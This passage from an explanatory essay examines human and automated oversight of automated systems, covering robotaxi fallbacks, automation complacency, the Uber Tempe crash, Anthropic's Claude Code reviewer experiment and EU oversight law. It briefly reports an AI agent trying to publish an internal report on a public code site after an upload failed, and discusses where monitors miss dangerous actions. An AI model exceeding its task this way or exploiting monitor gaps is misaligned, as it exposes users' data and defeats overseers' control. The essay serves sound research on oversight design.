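Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. A company can plan for surges by having more helpers on call or fewer cars on the road. Zoox, for example, wrote to Markey that it monitors how busy its helpers are and will bring in more of them, move work to another center, or reduce the number of available robotaxis. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote help. Markey's office found no federal standards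 for remote help.

### When nobody can answer

If the connection fails, the car has to act without an answer. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and if one of its centers goes down, another takes over the work. Motional's cars stop in a safe position, moving to one if necessary. Aurora requires that a truck remain safe even if a helper never responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands so that a car doesn't act on advice about a street that has since changed.

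These fallbacks suit a single car on an ordinary road. Markey's office objects that they assume the car can reach a safe place without guidance, and a car often requests guidance because its software can't work out how to proceed. A car stuck behind a fallen tree can at least stay where it is, but one stopped on a railroad crossing has to move. If its software doesn't detect the danger and the connection is lost, the person who might have noticed it can't help.

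Stopping also becomes less safe when many cars do it together. A row of stopped cars on a narrow street can hold up an ambulance, so switching off doesn't always have the value of zero that the off-switch game assigns it. A blackout that disables traffic lights could disrupt mobile networks too, and the cars could lose contact with their human helpers just when they need the most help. A company therefore needs to test its fallback on a whole fleet with no connection, as well as on one car that has lost its signal.

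## People who approve or watch an AI system's actions

People who supervise an AI system that seldom asks for help have to notice problems themselves, unlike those who help a robotaxi when it asks. Some supervisors are in the loop, like a programmer who approves each command before a coding agent runs it. Others are on the loop, like a safety driver in a self-driving test car. In both jobs, supervisors who almost never see a mistake tend to stop looking for one, which researchers call automation complacency.

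### Why attention fades

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described most of the problem decades before anyone used AI agents. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left operators to watch the equipment and take over when it failed.

People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention to a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

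An alarm can monitor the system in place of a person, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Even a fairly accurate alarm for rare events will mostly go off when nothing is wrong. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, and that an alarm goes off for 90% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it will go off for 90 dangerous ones and 4,995 safe ones. A supervisor who dismisses every alarm will therefore be right about 98% of them.

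Supervisors are also often short of time. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a machine within seconds can't do that. Officials who review a program's decisions are often rushed too. "Oftentimes the human overseers are on a tight schedule," Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025).

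Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who used to control a plant well may be worse at it after years of watching a machine do it. The machine usually hands over control when something has gone wrong, so the operator then needs more skill than usual.

Bainbridge also thought that part of the job was impossible. If a company uses a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people, no person can check those decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. In a later retrospective, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch concluded that the problems Bainbridge described remained.

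### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The timeline below comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

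| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects an object in the road |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could now see the pedestrian |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent, but holds back the brakes for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

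The software kept switching between classifying the object as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. With each change it treated the pedestrian as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Uber had designed the one-second delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to let the operator take control. By the end of the delay, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber's software wasn't designed to brake as hard as it could just to soften an impact. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the car's radar might have interfered with Uber's, so the operator was the last safeguard.

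An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to avoid her. But the operator streamed a video on her phone throughout the trip and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight.

Streaming a video at work is misconduct, and we can't tell from one crash how much the automation contributed to it. But the NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It had found inattention and overreliance on automation in earlier crashes, including the 2016 Tesla crash with the white truck. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and research cited by the NTSB finds that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

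Uber could have expected the problem and had the means to discover it. Its cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. About five months before the crash, the company had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one, leaving one person to watch the road and occasionally enter notes on a tablet. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as one of several contributing factors.

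After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed cameras that alert operators who look away for several seconds. It also left the Volvo's emergency braking on and phased out the one-second delay. The braking changes may matter more than the others because they work even when nobody is paying attention. In a closed-course test that recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

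### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these requests, which doesn't prove that they are careless, since nearly all the commands may be safe. Anthropic had to plant dangerous commands to find out whether users notice them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of an automated reviewer, a model that checks an agent's actions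 and blocks those that look harmful.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were blocked only by the reviewer and 6 only by a tester. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
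| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command needs approval from both the person and the reviewer, the reviewer stops 937 dangerous commands and the person stops 6 more, for a total of 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person therefore raises detection by only 0.6 percentage points. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer missed. They caught 6, which suggests that these commands were harder for people to catch too.

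The result also depends on whether the person can overrule the reviewer. If the person could, and approved the same commands as in the study, the two together would stop only the 137 commands that both blocked, or 13%. Real users would probably be more careful after a warning, but a habit of clicking "approve" could let through many of the commands the reviewer blocked.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The reviewer's rate didn't change. We'd expect this pattern from automation complacency, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 or more requests may have clicked faster from the start.

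The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command and may have been less careful than real users. Knowing they were being evaluated, though, may have made them more careful. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and the result supports a change that makes the product more convenient. I would want an independent replication before relying on the exact numbers. But real users would have to be more than six times as good as these testers to match the reviewer, so the reviewer would probably still do better.

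Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do riskier work.

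Many users had already stopped checking every command. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. In August, Anthropic made the automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

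### What the reviewer gets wrong

An automated reviewer's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the false-alarm rate for an earlier version of the auto mode reviewer, in which a quick check flagged anything suspicious and a slower one then reasoned about the flagged commands. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. With both stages, the rate was 0.4%.

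If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, about one in six of the two-stage reviewer's blocks would be justified, compared with about one in 90 for the quick check alone. False alarms are also less disruptive here than in a control room, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task when the reviewer blocks a command. The software prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

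The same version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions Claude had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

The user knows what they meant, which gives them an advantage over the reviewer. The testers in the August study had less of this advantage because the projects weren't theirs, so an attentive user working on a familiar project might add more than 0.6 points. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

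### Do a person and an AI beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results.

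People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The second comparison varied a lot with the task and with who was stronger:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
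| Creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks. But the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after getting input from the AI. Whether this helps depends on which of the AI's answers the person changes. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *f* the share of its wrong answers that the person fixes, and *s* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Then

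change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s

If an AI is right 73% of the time, a person checking its answers has to be at least 2.7 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, or the two together will do worse than the AI alone. That ratio rises to 99 when the AI is right 99% of the time.

One research team tested an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. The first was spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 55% of the time and people using the AI were right 69% of the time, so they must have overruled at least 5% of the AI's right answers. On the second task, classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

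Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Dividing the work in advance, so that the AI does only the parts it is better at, may be more promising, but only three of the experiments tried it.

These experiments are several years old, and researchers chose the tasks, so the averages may not describe AI systems in everyday use. The finding about relative strength will probably hold up longer. As AI improves, it outperforms people on more tasks, and those are the tasks where adding a person reduced performance the most.

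In a newer trial that fits this pattern, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors written cases to diagnose. The doctors scored 75% with their usual resources. With a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs, they scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the AI went first. The AI helped the doctors, but the trial doesn't show that their input improved on the AI's own work. The AI alone scored 87%, and the differences between that score and the two combined scores were too small to be sure of.

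Doctors can also adopt an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, researchers put serious errors into some of the suggestions that doctors could get from ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT. Those who received flawed suggestions did significantly worse than those who received sound ones.

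### Do people lose the skill to judge?

A supervisor who relies on AI for long enough may lose the ability to tell when it is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced it. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have come to depend on the software, but differences in patients or season could also explain some of the drop.

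*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
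| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Afterward, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start, in an analysis that accounted for differences between individual doctors.

The two studies' findings may be compatible. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the data are consistent with anything from a 24% drop in the odds to a 12% rise, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely there, but a smaller one is possible. The studies also counted different kinds of growth, and neither assigned doctors to AI at random. Loss of skill in medicine is therefore a reasonable concern, but there is no firm evidence of how large it is. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there was "no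 established solution against deskilling right now".

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

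- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behavior
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

The measures must be proportionate to the risk and to how much the system does on its own. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately check a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

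These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved their start date for stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they now start on August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

Article 14 rightly mentions overreliance, but awareness of the risk may not be enough to prevent it. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and flawed advice still misled them. The article also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch. A company could give its staff training, clear displays and a stop button, and those staff might still miss most of the system's mistakes. The article's effect will depend largely on whether regulators ask for evidence that the oversight works.

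### Can required oversight make things worse?

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Green argues that such policies can also do harm. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person checks every decision, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person instead of the agency or the company that sold the software.

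Green would make the institution responsible instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. An agency that wanted its staff to approve hundreds of actions a day would have to explain why those staff would do better than Anthropic's testers.

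Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Somebody who loses a benefit or a job because of a program's decision may want a person to hear their side and answer for the decision. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* points out that people can respond to new arguments and to circumstances that a program doesn't take into account. CCR Voices reports that an EU declaration on digital rights includes a commitment to a "right to a human decision", and that the idea is gaining acceptance elsewhere.

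Psyche also warns that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. Appeals may be an exception, because the decisions people appeal are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a program gets 1% of all its decisions wrong, but 20% of those that people appeal. To do more good than harm, a reviewer who checks every decision has to be more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. A reviewer who hears only appeals has to be more than four times as likely. The person appealing can also supply facts that the program never had.

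Appeals come after the decision, though, so they can't prevent immediate or irreversible harm, and some people with good cases won't appeal. Appeals also provide accountability only if the reviewer has the time and authority to change the result. Green's objection is compatible with the case for appeals, because an agency can give people somebody to appeal to without claiming that this person makes the algorithm safe.

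### Designs that keep people's attention

Supervisors can contribute more when they are asked fewer, larger questions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude presents. People evidently think harder about plans, but this doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger, since many of those rejections may just mean that the user wanted something different.

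A plan can't include what an agent decides to do later. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A person approving a plan beforehand wouldn't have seen that step, but an automated reviewer blocked it. So it makes sense for people to approve the plan and for software to check the individual commands.

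Some users of automated review still check actions themselves when a mistake would be serious. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at companies that use Anthropic's automated reviewer. An engineer at the software company Gusto still checks each action by hand when working on live systems, and engineers at two other companies want to approve messages to other people before Claude sends them. Anthropic published these customer stories, so they are better as examples than as evidence of safety.

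A company can also plant test cases. If 1 in 1,000 commands is dangerous, a programmer who sees 200 a day will come across one about once a week. If the company adds a harmless fake to every 100 commands, the programmer will see about two a day that look dangerous. The company also learns how well its programmers are supervising. Twenty fakes are enough to distinguish a programmer who catches 90% of them from one who catches 14%.

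Bainbridge warned against a cruder version of this idea, in which designers make the computer itself fail more often to keep operators alert, because operators then stop trusting it. She cites an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made all the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Fake cases should damage trust less if the software reveals afterward that they were tests. However, people may learn to recognize them, and Anthropic's study can't show whether regular tests would keep people alert, because each tester saw only one.

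Supervisors can also make their own judgment before they see the AI's. This should make them less likely to adopt its mistakes, and it gives them practice. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders with doctors and found that going first did not improve their scores. Doctors who went first scored 82% overall, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant.

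The trial may be a poor test of independent judgment, because the AI was usually right, so copying it was a good strategy. The AI's judgment wasn't always independent either. When the doctor went first, the AI saw the doctor's answers, and its analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Developers could fix this by having the AI finish its analysis before it sees the doctor's.

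None of these designs replaces practice at the task itself. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that was impractical, training them regularly on a simulator. She expected operators of the most reliable systems to need the most training, since they would get the least experience from real failures.
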